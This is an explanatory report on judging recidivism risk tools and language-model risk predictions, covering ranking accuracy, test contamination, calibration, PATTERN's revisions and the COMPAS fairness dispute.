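Lin and colleagues tested it with 645 online participants, who made 32,250 predictions. Participants gave probabilities, which the researchers converted to yes or no using a 50% cutoff. The researchers randomly chose which participants learned the outcome after each case. The table shows the share of correct answers about the Broward defendants. The last row is calculated from the base rates.

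| Who or what predicted | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who learned each outcome | 64% | 83% |
| People who did not | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

Dressel and Farid's result held up for any rearrest. For violent rearrest, people without feedback did far worse than someone who answered "no" every time. They overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly gave the base rate. COMPAS's 89% accuracy isn't much of an achievement either, since answering "no" every time would have matched it.

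Overestimating everyone's risk lowers accuracy without necessarily putting people in the wrong order, so Lin and colleagues also compared rankings. They used the two LSI-R groups, for which they had ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drinking. Participants ranked people about as well as the tools did when the descriptions were short, but less well when the descriptions included the extra facts. In the southwestern group, the half that participants rated riskier contained 58% of those who reoffended, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a regression the researchers fitted themselves. The midwestern figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. The extra facts helped participants only a little, though they did not confuse them, while the regression could give each fact a suitable weight.

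So both findings can be right. People predict about as well as a formula when they see a few facts that strongly predict reoffending, about half the group reoffends, and they quickly learn from their mistakes. Bail hearings mostly lack these conditions. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to write down their risk estimates and later show them the outcomes. They expect this to correct a tendency to overestimate risk, but doubt that it would improve judges' ranking of people as much.

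The experiment favored human judgment in one respect, because every extra fact was relevant to reoffending. But it may have understated what professionals can do, since the participants were laypeople. The New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with real judges and reached a similar conclusion about missed hearings.

### Why more data and complex models have added little

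For the Broward defendants, predictions from two facts were 67% accurate, and a regression on all the facts in the descriptions was 68% accurate. Holsinger and colleagues explain that few of COMPAS's questions about changeable circumstances count towards its overall risk score, so the contrast Dressel and Farid stress between their two facts and the 137 that COMPAS uses exaggerates how much information goes to waste. Still, other research also suggests that simple models can match more complex ones. Route Fifty describes work by Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University in which a few rules based on age, sex and previous convictions matched COMPAS. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) found that models simple enough for a person to follow predicted as well as opaque ones. The 2022 review found that logistic regression performed about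 as well as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

One likely reason is that the facts overlap. People with drug problems, no job and friends in trouble with the police tend to have long records too, so those facts add less to a formula that already includes the record. Much of what decides the outcome also happens after the prediction, such as whether a defendant finds work or gets into a fight, and whether a patrol car is nearby. Farid thought COMPAS had reached the limit of how accurate it could be.

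However, part of that ceiling comes from using accuracy as the measure. When Lin and colleagues gave their regression the ten extra facts, its accuracy barely changed but its AUC rose. Few people in those groups had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer was almost always "no". If new information moves someone's estimate from 10% to 30%, the answer is still "no" and accuracy doesn't change, though a judge choosing whom to supervise would want to know. Studies that report only accuracy can miss such improvements in ranking. They also provide little evidence about free text, which most of these models never used.

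Two tools with the same AUC can still give the same person different risk ratings. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Many equally accurate models can exist for the same data, and the study proposes favouring the lowest predicted risk when their predictions for a prisoner differ. If the imagined county replaced the PSA with an equally good tool, some defendants would move from low to high risk and others from high to low, with no gain in prediction to justify either change.

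### Language models and short case descriptions

The first tests of language models used the same Broward records. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave models the records of 50 defendants, including their outcomes, and then asked the models to predict the outcomes of others. They cautioned that datasets like this one contain errors and measurement biases that make them a poor guide to real-world effects.

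Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo descriptions of the 1,000 defendants from Dressel and Farid's experiment. The models saw no examples and had to answer yes or no. On average, their accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's 65%, although none was built for the task. The best came close to COMPAS only when the description included the defendant's race. None did better than the pooled human answers.

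All three language models answered "yes" too often, by amounts that differed between racial groups. Police had rearrested 47.6% of the defendants, and the human and COMPAS predictions were close to that rate. The models agreed with the human majority on 83% to 87% of defendants, but with COMPAS on only 60% to 67%. The models seem to have reproduced lay judgment, including some of its mistakes. When Mallari and colleagues added the COMPAS score or the human answers to the request, accuracy rose and "yes" answers fell. The COMPAS score helped more, even though the request attributed the human answers, which came from online workers, to "expert judges".

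Mallari and colleagues also added a stock portrait matched to each defendant's recorded demographics. Although the portraits gave the models no new information about the defendants, the models generally answered "yes" less often and became more accurate. Blank placeholder images and randomly assigned portraits had much the same effect, so the researchers concluded that the presence of an image mattered more than what it showed. But they had also changed the instructions for these runs. Because GPT-4o usually refused to answer when it received a photo, they told the models to act as a judge deciding how likely a person was to reoffend. That instruction could account for some or all of the change.

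The researchers also tried a prompt meant to prevent discrimination, telling the models that the law forbade them to consider race, gender, age or any other protected characteristic. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same. Llama's fell in almost every condition, because it largely stopped answering "yes", and the prompt led to more refusals. Age is one of the best predictors of rearrest and counts towards the PSA score, so a model that really ignored it would probably rank people less accurately. A county that copied such a prompt from a supplier's guide would change what information the tool can use, perhaps without realising it.

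These results come from models that are now outdated. The experiment also could not show how well the models ranked people, because yes-or-no answers only sort people into two groups. A model that answers "yes" too often might still rank defendants well, but testing that requires a graded score.

### What the 2026 studies found

Some recent studies compare language models' judgments with human decisions rather than with what people went on to do. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025) made a similar comparison using the HCR-20, a guide that clinicians use to judge the risk of violence. Agreement with experts may be useful to know, but it isn't evidence that a model predicts well. The New York parole board's decisions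 were only weakly related to predicted risk, so a model that agreed perfectly with that board would rank people badly.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) did use outcomes to test whether a language model's predictions could make trial results more precise. One of its tests reanalysed a natural experiment in which 1,003 people arrested on drug-related charges in Washington, DC, were randomly assigned to judges. The outcome was whether they were arrested again within four years.

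When the researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini about each defendant separately, it predicted that nobody would reoffend. That is the opposite of the excess of "yes" answers in Broward County, and a good reason not to rely on a model's yes-or-no answers. So they gave it two defendants at a time and asked which was more likely to reoffend, which is close to what AUC measures. They had first used a conventional model to sort the defendants into ten groups of similar predicted risk, and the language model compared people only within a group. It compared every pair in both orders, because it slightly favoured whoever came first. Each defendant's score was the share of their comparisons in which the model picked them as the riskier. The 99,606 comparisons took about 26 hours and $6.

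The score added nothing detectable to the standard variables. The model's short explanations and its choices suggest that it relied mainly on previous arrests and convictions. That is sensible in general, but it misled the model here because previous record did not predict rearrest in this group. Even age predicted it only weakly. Still, this was a small and fairly old model, and it was given only facts that a regression could already use. The same model helped when Lowe and colleagues gave it the text of scientific abstracts and asked about future citations. For papers in *Science*, the gain in precision was equivalent to having nearly 50% more data.

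That leaves open whether a stronger model could do better with a rich record to read. Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, asked seven language models to assess rearrest risk from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. As a benchmark they used a machine-learning model fitted to 4,000 cases, which drew on 91 variables from administrative records. GPT-5 predicted better than the benchmark, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for the task. (Its written justifications did not reliably explain its predictions, which matters for anyone who wants to challenge one.)

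This is the best evidence so far for the supplier's argument that case files contain useful information that points tables miss. GPT-5 may have won because the transcripts held better information than the 91 variables, or because it made better use of what both contained. Testing GPT-5 on the 91 variables alone would help to separate these explanations. A bail file may also contain less information than the transcript of a parole hearing, where people can talk at length about their past and their plans for release. It may consist of only a police report and a page of interview notes.

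### How much 113 cases can show

The precision of an AUC depends mostly on how many people fall into the smaller outcome group. Suppose police rearrested 25 of the 113 people and a model's AUC was 0.70. A standard formula for the standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error, is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Here A is the AUC, m is the number of people with the outcome, and n is the number without it. Q₁ is A/(2 − A), and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.70, m = 25 and n = 88, the standard error is 0.064. The 95% interval runs from about 0.58, which is not much better than guessing, to about 0.82, which would be excellent.

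Comparing two models on the same people is less noisy. If the 113 happen to include several quiet first-time offenders whom police later arrested unexpectedly, both models will probably rank them too low. Both AUCs will fall, but the gap between them may hardly change. In symbols, the squared standard error of the gap is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂, where r is the correlation between the two models' chance errors. If each standard error is 0.064, the 95% margin on the gap is:

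| Correlation between the models' errors | Margin on the difference in AUC |
|---|---|
| 0, as with two separate groups of people | ±0.18 |
| 0.5 | ±0.12 |
| 0.8 | ±0.08 |

Even in a paired comparison, GPT-5 would need an AUC lead of around 0.1 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Laqueur and Copus also tried seven language models, and the best of seven will usually look better than it is. If all seven were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the top one would beat their shared true AUC by about 0.06 through luck alone. The result is a strong reason to repeat the test with GPT-5 on new cases, but a weak reason to buy any tool.

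### When the model may already have read the outcome

A language model learns from a huge collection of text, which may include the answers to a test. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders rarely know what the training text contained. A points table doesn't have this problem if its developers keep the test cases out of the data they fit it to.

Language models could easily have seen the Broward defendants' outcomes in training, because the records have been online for a decade and many papers discuss them. The models' mediocre results on these records suggest that they did not recall much. Parole records can be public too. Laqueur and Venancio's *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* uses hearing transcripts, and Büschken, Donnelly and Allenby used GPT-4.1 to analyse publicly available ones. A transcript does not reveal what the person did after release,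 but a model may also have seen a newspaper report of a later arrest. A distinctive crime or home town could be enough to connect the two, even without a name.

A few such cases can matter in a small test. In the earlier example with 25 rearrested people, a model with a true AUC of 0.70 would score about 0.74 if it had read about the later arrests of three of them and ranked those three highest. That gain would disappear in a real bail hearing, where the outcome hasn't happened yet.

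Lowe and colleagues checked their test on scientific papers for contamination in two ways. First, they compared the model's direct predictions of citations with its ratings of qualities such as writing. Leaked outcomes would have helped the direct predictions most, but the ratings were more useful for all five journals. Second, they gave the model papers that had appeared in *Science* and asked where the authors should submit them. It never suggested *Science* unprompted and chose it only 12% of the time from a list of four journals. These checks are easy to run, but they can miss knowledge that affects an answer without showing up in replies to other questions. Lowe and colleagues advise particular caution with well-known datasets.

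The county would do better to test the model on outcomes that occurred after its training text ended. The supplier would have to state that date, turn off any web search and confirm that no later update had added newer text. Removing names from the files also helps, but is not enough on its own.

### What a claim of 30% better accuracy must state

Michigan's prison department began piloting a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The system helps to decide each prisoner's security level, which affects freedom of movement and access to education. The department developed it with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, and expects it to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, according to the announcement reproduced in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict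 Prisoner Behavior* that the announcement does not explain how the figure was calculated and does not call the tool AI.

"30% more accurate" could mean very different things. The starting values in this table are invented.

| What improved by 30% | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| AUC above the 0.50 that guessing gives | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Share of violent prisoners flagged | 40% | 52% |
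| Share of predictions that were wrong | 20% | 14% |

An AUC of 0.78 would be a major advance on 0.60, while 0.63 might be within the margin of error. The department could flag a larger share of violent prisoners by flagging more people, without ranking them any better. By 7 December the meaning of the claim had also changed. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes a goal of reducing the risk of violence by 30%, which is a claim about how safe the prisons will be, and a better forecast does not by itself prevent assaults.

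To make the claim checkable, the department would have to publish the old and new values of a named measure, with intervals. It would also have to define violence and the follow-up period, and state whether the tool was tested on prisoners whose records weren't used to build it. Past placement also complicates testing. Some dangerous people will have clean records because the old system held them at the highest security level, where prisoners have fewer opportunities to attack anyone. The department plans to use the pilot to find out how well the tool performs before deciding on wider use, so it could still publish all of this.

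### The county's ranking test

Before anyone sees a result, the county should write down the outcome it will measure, the question it will ask the model and the smallest improvement that would justify a change. The county already has a free tool, the PSA, whose arithmetic a defendant can check, so a language model that only matches it offers no reason to switch. An improvement in AUC of 0.05 over the PSA might be a reasonable minimum.

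The test should use defendants whom the county's judges released after the model's training text ended and whose cases have since finished. Staff would give the model each file as it stood before the bail hearing and record the probability of rearrest it gives. They would then compare its ranking of these defendants with rankings from the PSA score, a formula based on age and previous convictions, and a regression fitted to the county's older cases. Running the model again with only the nine PSA facts would show whether the rest of the file improves its ranking. Judges could also record their own estimates before they see any score.

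Language models tend to give round numbers, so many defendants may get the same estimate, such as 30%. The county should count each tie as half correct. If it counted ties as fully correct, a model that gave everyone 30% would appear to have a perfect AUC of 1.

Sample size will limit what the county can conclude. If judges release 600 people and police rearrest 120 of them, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.70 is about ±0.06. The margin on the difference between two tools' AUCs is similar if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the county could detect a large improvement but not one of 0.05. Violent arrests are much harder to study because there are fewer of them. New York City's rate implies about 22 among 600 people, which would give a margin of ±0.12, no better than with the 113 parole transcripts. Reducing that margin to ±0.05 would take about 3,700 released defendants, so a small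 county would have to pool its cases with its neighbours or wait several years.

Someone other than the supplier should run the test. The supplier can try several models or wordings on one set of cases, and the county can then test the best version on another set. The supplier may need to process the files, but it should never receive the outcomes. Otherwise it could train the next version on them, and that version would do well on the same cases next year even if it were no better at predicting new ones.

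## Checking that the stated probabilities match outcomes

Suppose a model gives 100 defendants a 10% chance of rearrest, another 100 a 20% chance and another 100 a 30% chance, and police later rearrest 10, 20 and 30 of them. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and their AUC is 0.64. Now suppose an update doubles every score, to 20%, 40% and 60%. The defendants stay in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.64, but the scores now imply 120 rearrests when there were only 60. A judge who jails everyone above 25% would jail 200 of the 300 defendants instead of 100.

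A model can also be calibrated without ranking defendants by risk. If it gave all 300 defendants the average risk of 20%, it would be calibrated but couldn't distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) makes this point about any model that always returns the average. A county therefore needs to test both ranking and calibration.

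### Building a calibration table

The imagined county can reuse its ranking test data on 600 released defendants, 120 of whom police rearrested. Staff group the defendants by the probability the model gave them. In each group, they add up the probabilities to get the expected number of rearrests, then compare it with the actual number. If the model's scores are finer than the round numbers below, staff can group them into bands such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In this invented result, the model ranks people sensibly but overstates the risk in every group.

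| Stated probability | Defendants | Rearrests implied | Actual rearrests | Actual rate | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 15 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 27 | 18% | 16% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 36 | 30% | 31% |
| 70% | 80 | 56 | 37 | 46% | 51% |
| All | 600 | 201 | 120 | 20% | 20% |

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE):

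ECE = (1/n) × Σ |actual rearrests − rearrests implied|

The sum runs over the groups, and n is the number of people. Here the gaps are 5, 15, 18, 24 and 19, which add up to 81, so the error is 81/600, or 13.5 percentage points. This number is useful for comparing models, but a reader can't tell from it whether the scores are too high or too low. A judge needs to know that a score of "70%" has meant an actual rate of 46%. The 46% is also uncertain because it comes from 80 people, and the true rate could be from about 35% to 57%.

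### Correcting the scale with local outcomes

The simplest correction is to replace each stated probability with the actual rate in its group, so "70%" becomes 46%. This works well when the groups are large. In small groups, chance can distort the rates so much that the corrected scores rank some people below others whose original scores were lower.

A steadier method applies one correction to everyone. The last column of the table shows the result of multiplying each person's odds by 0.44, where odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. For example, a score of 50% has odds of 1, which the correction lowers to 0.44. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.44/1.44, or 31%. The county would choose 0.44 because it lowers the total number of rearrests implied by the scores to 120, the number that happened.

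A more flexible version estimates two numbers:

log odds (corrected) = a + b × log odds (stated)

Changing *a* moves every score up or down, and setting *b* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. As long as *b* is positive, the defendants stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change, so recalibration can't fix a model that ranks people badly. It does connect a language model's "35%" to real outcomes, because the county can then say which past cases the number is based on.

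The corrected scores fit these 600 people partly because the county used the same people to calculate the correction. The county should check the corrected scores on later cases before any judge sees them.

### Why a calibrated score goes out of date

If police stop arresting people for drug possession and the rearrest rate falls from 20% to 15%, the scores will be too high on average, even if they still rank people just as well. Text reminders could likewise make scores for missed hearings too high. A change in release policy can make scores too low. If judges used to jail some people for reasons the records don't mention and begin to release them, the released defendants at each score may be riskier than before. This may be why Laqueur and Copus's parole model predicted too few arrests after the New York board became more lenient in 2017.

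The county can look for such changes by comparing predicted and actual rearrests every few months. If the model predicts 120 rearrests among 600 people and is still well calibrated, the actual number will usually fall between about 100 and 140. A count of 150 would be a good reason to recalibrate. The county will detect changes late, though, because it can't count outcomes until cases finish.

### When the outcome is rare

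In the county's first example, where the base rate was 30%, police rearrested six in ten flagged people. Suppose a tool for violent arrests has the same sensitivity (60%) and false positive rate (17%), but only 30 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested for violence. The tool flags 18 of those 30 and 165 of the other 970. Only 18 of the 183 flagged people, or 10%, will be arrested for violence.

In general, if S is the sensitivity, F the false positive rate and B the base rate:

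positive predictive value = S × B / [S × B + F × (1 − B)]

When B is small, the second term in the brackets dominates. The false positive rate would have to fall from 17% to below 2% for half of the flagged people to be true cases, with sensitivity still at 60%.

The flag is still informative. Of the 817 people without it, 12 (1.5%) will be arrested for violence, so flagged people are nearly seven times as likely to be arrested for violence. That might justify offering them closer supervision, but jailing all 183 to prevent 18 violent arrests is much harder to defend.

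### What "high risk" stands for

A judge who sees "high risk of violence" next to a name is unlikely to guess that it means a 10% chance. The federal prison tool PATTERN shows how much the meaning of a label can vary within one system. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people for three years after they left federal prison. In the table, "any recidivism" means an arrest (excluding most traffic offences) or a return to federal custody.

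| PATTERN label | Men, any recidivism | Men, violent arrest | Women, any recidivism | Women, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 10.3% | 33.7% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 21.1% | 55.8% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 38.7% | 69.7% | 21.4% |

Within each column, rates rise with the risk label, but most men labeled "high" risk for violence had no violent arrest within three years (39% did). Women labeled "high" on that scale were about as likely to have a violent arrest as men labeled "medium." Men labeled "low" on the general scale had a 31% recidivism rate, not far below the 39% violent arrest rate for "high" risk men.

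Describing risk in words has a similar problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites research in which people interpreted the same verbal description of risk very differently, and expert panels and the public disagreed about what probability words meant. These studies concern clinicians and the public, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. The county could easily get direct evidence by asking each of its judges to write down what percentage they take "high risk of violence" to mean. If the answers range from 10% to 80%, some judges are misreading the risk. A sentence such as "of 100 people with this score, about 10 were arrested for violence before trial" leaves less room for misunderstanding.

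### PATTERN's errors and revisions

PATTERN is a useful case because its official reviewers have published so much about what went wrong. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Federal Bureau of Prisons to assess every prisoner's risk of recidivism, which it does with PATTERN, and to offer programmes that might reduce that risk. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, which can move them sooner to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days instead. Prisoners at medium or high risk have to petition the warden before their credits count.

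The First Step Act allowed 210 days to produce its risk assessment system, and a government shutdown took up part of that time. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the developers built the tool on 149,269 people released between the 2009 and 2013 financial years and tested it on 73,701 released in the next two. For each sex, they made one points table for any recidivism and another for violent recidivism. They converted regression coefficients into whole points. On the men's table for any recidivism, a coefficient of 0.07 for each age band became 7 points per band, so the youngest men get 35 points for age and the oldest get none.

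Prisons began using version 1.2 in January 2020. That autumn, two outside consultants reviewed the developers' data and code and found that the published points were wrong for three items. Two counted double and one counted half. One published cut point was also wrong.

The data used to set the weights had more serious errors. The developers measured age and 11 other items at release, although prison staff score them at an assessment that may happen much earlier. They counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed work programme. People who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind.

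When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of 60 weights changed. They compared the old and new versions on everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020 and found that about one in ten would have moved to a different risk level. Among men, 5,130 would have moved between low and medium risk, 2,793 of them down and 2,337 up. The Justice Department promised to rescore affected prisoners immediately.

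These problems barely showed in the AUC. Version 1.2 had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 in its developers' tests. The corrected version 1.3 had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The corrections hardly affected how well the tool ranked people overall, but they could change the risk category of a man whose score was a few points from a cutoff.

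The department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, and the attorney general changed the cut points on the general tables the same month. On the men's table, "low" now covers 6 to 39 points. The new cut points changed who counts as low risk, and the National Institute of Justice reports that this reduced the tool's racial impact. Moving a cut point doesn't change anyone's score or how often people with that score reoffend, so it can't correct a score that corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups.

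### Over- and under-prediction by race and sex

The 2024 revalidation found that the same PATTERN score corresponds to different recidivism rates for different groups. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each group's three-year recidivism rate and that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A negative figure means that the tool overstates the group's risk relative to white people's. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

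| Group | Men, any recidivism | Men, violent arrest | Women, any recidivism | Women, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | (+0.9) |
| Native American | +12.5 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | (+2.2) |
| Asian | −9.3 | (−2.1) | (−9.9) | (−3.3) |

The general scale overstates Black men's risk relative to white men's, while the violence scale understates it. Taking points off Black men's scores on both scales would therefore make the violence scale understate their risk even more. On the general scale, the gaps for Black men and women had grown since the previous year's revalidation.

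According to the counts in the report's appendix, 56% of Native American men with a "low" general label reoffended within three years, as did 55% of Black men with a "medium" label. Although these rates are nearly equal, only the "low" label counts towards the faster rate of credit.

The reviewers suggest that changes in arrest rates over time may explain some of the differences. Those changes can't explain all of them, because the overstatement of Black women's risk was already present in the data used to develop the tool. Laqueur and Copus would expect overstatement if long arrest records partly reflect heavier policing, though the revalidation can't establish that they do. The Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead of rearrest, which might reduce the differences. In 2024 the reviewers did not know when that data would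 be ready.

Everyone in that revalidation left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards. The next group, released from October 2019, includes the first people whose scores could affect their release date. The reviewers warned that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed both early releases and arrests, which would make any change in calibration hard to interpret.

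Version 1.3 of PATTERN was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 75% of 57,902 people who entered federal prison between June 2022 and March 2024 had their first risk assessment within the required 28 days. A late assessment can delay when someone starts earning time credits at the faster rate. The Justice Department's duty to report to Congress each year on the First Step Act lapsed in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it. In September, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee time credits and the rest of its work under the Act. The announcement does not mention PATTERN.

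### Probabilities from language models

Cruz and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models' probabilities match outcomes. They described people from the US census survey to 17 models, using ten facts about each person, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They posed the question as multiple choice and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. Separately, they asked each model to state the probability as a number.

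| Model | AUC, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice | AUC, stated number | Calibration error, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 24 points | 0.83 | 5 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat version | 0.85 | 21 points | 0.84 | 11 points |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.86 | 27 points | 0.84 | 25 points |
| Regression on 1.5 million people | 0.79 | 3 points | – | – |

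The language models ranked people better than the regression did, without any training for the task, but their probabilities were much less accurate. In the multiple-choice format, chat models tended to be overconfident, giving scores close to 0 or 1 even when the facts left the answer uncertain. Asking for a number instead usually helped. This change alone cut GPT-4o mini's calibration error from 24 points to 5, so a county that recalibrates a model for one wording can't assume that the correction will work for another.

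Two of the models were also miscalibrated by race. The worse of the two, Mixtral 8x22B, scored Black people an average of 17 points lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the other models had no such striking gap. Each of the five prediction tasks had at least one well-calibrated model, but not always the same one.

These models are now old, and income is easier to predict than rearrest. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 datasets, in areas such as finance and medicine. "Zero-shot" means the model is given no worked examples. The median calibration error was 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for a small Llama model. Both figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they may overstate the error of a product that has the model give a number.

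Ren and colleagues found that a model's scores for a task were often all too high or all too low, even when it ranked people well. The scores reflected which facts mattered but not how common the outcome was. The county can correct most of such an error with a single shift like the one in its table. But a model's AUC varied almost as much between questions about one dataset as it did across all the questions, so even if a model predicted missed hearings well, the county would know little about how well it predicts arrests for violent offenses.

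### Putting the number into words

The county might use a regression to calculate the probability and a language model only to explain it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested a similar setup with nine language models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4. They gave each model 100 simulated predictions of events such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, each in the form of a set of sampled probabilities. They asked the model to describe each prediction with one of seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

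The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same request again, but their phrases did not reliably match the numbers. They did worse when they had to describe how certain a prediction was. Giving them the correct summary figures made their wording depend less on the topic, but the wording still did not reliably match the numbers.

"Calibration" has a narrower meaning in this study. It measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for models that leave some phrases unused, so it doesn't measure how far a phrase is from the right percentage. A county can avoid the problem by printing the number in a fixed sentence that the model can't rewrite.

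### Higher ratings on invented cases

A small pilot suggests that language models may also rate violence risk higher than clinicians do. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, three experienced clinical criminologists and three chatbots from September 2024 each rated ten invented cases from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The chatbots' ratings averaged 3.4 and the criminologists' averaged 2.8. The chatbots gave a 4 or 5 in 47% of their ratings, compared with 30% for the criminologists. In one case, a criminologist gave weight to six months of better impulse control, while Claude treated the history of violence as a sign of high risk.

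The chatbots also agreed with one another more than the criminologists did, but agreement among three assessors doesn't make their ratings accurate. The people being assessed were invented, so there are no outcomes to show which group was better calibrated. The chatbots worked without the HCR-20 manual, and some of the reported percentages don't fit the number of ratings (7.7% of 30 would be 2.3 ratings). The difference is in the same direction as the excess of "yes" answers on the Broward cases, but that is only a reason to check for overstatement.

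### How much local data recalibration needs

Local recalibration can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, which seems to be a common fault in language models. It requires a record of the probability the model gave before each hearing and the outcome once the case has finished, with the same model version and question wording throughout. The 600 defendants in the county's table are enough for this, because their overall rearrest rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

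Finer corrections need far more data. Suppose 60 of the 600 defendants belong to a minority group and the group's average corrected score is 20%. The margin of error on the group's actual rate would be about 10 points, so the county could easily miss a gap as large as those in PATTERN. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 680 released defendants from that group alone. Even the federal system's 2024 revalidation included only 96 Asian women, one of whom was arrested for violence.

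Recalibration doesn't solve the selective labels problem either, because the correction is based only on defendants whom judges released.

Stated probabilities are hardest to check for violent arrests because they are rare. Even if the county had outcomes for all 1,000 people in the rare-outcome example, its estimate for the flagged group would be based on 18 arrests among 183 people. The true rate could be from about 6% to 15%, so a report that gives the rate as 10% should also give that range.

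## Choosing between fairness measures that conflict

A risk score can be well calibrated for two racial groups and still needlessly flag far more people in one of them. COMPAS did this in Broward County, Florida, and the resulting dispute still shapes how researchers judge risk tools. The two sides used different measures of fairness. Researchers soon proved that no realistic tool could have satisfied both, because Black and white defendants in the county had different rearrest rates.

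### What ProPublica measured

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. An 18-year-old Black woman had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS scored her risk at 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had already served five years for armed robbery had shoplifted $86 worth of tools, and he scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for another theft. Journalists can select a striking pair of cases, so the claim of bias depends on the statistics.

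For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The reporters matched names and birth dates to court records up to April 2016, and found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases they checked. They counted a new offence within two years as recidivism if it led to a jail booking, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

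COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as flags because Northpointe told agencies in its guide that both tend to attract more interest from supervisors. The table covers the defendants with enough follow-up.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
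| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people whom police rearrested, it missed a much larger share of white defendants than Black defendants. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio.

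### The replies, and an error both sides missed

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. The company argued that flagged defendants had about the same chance of rearrest in both groups, as the last row of the table shows. It also objected that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates.

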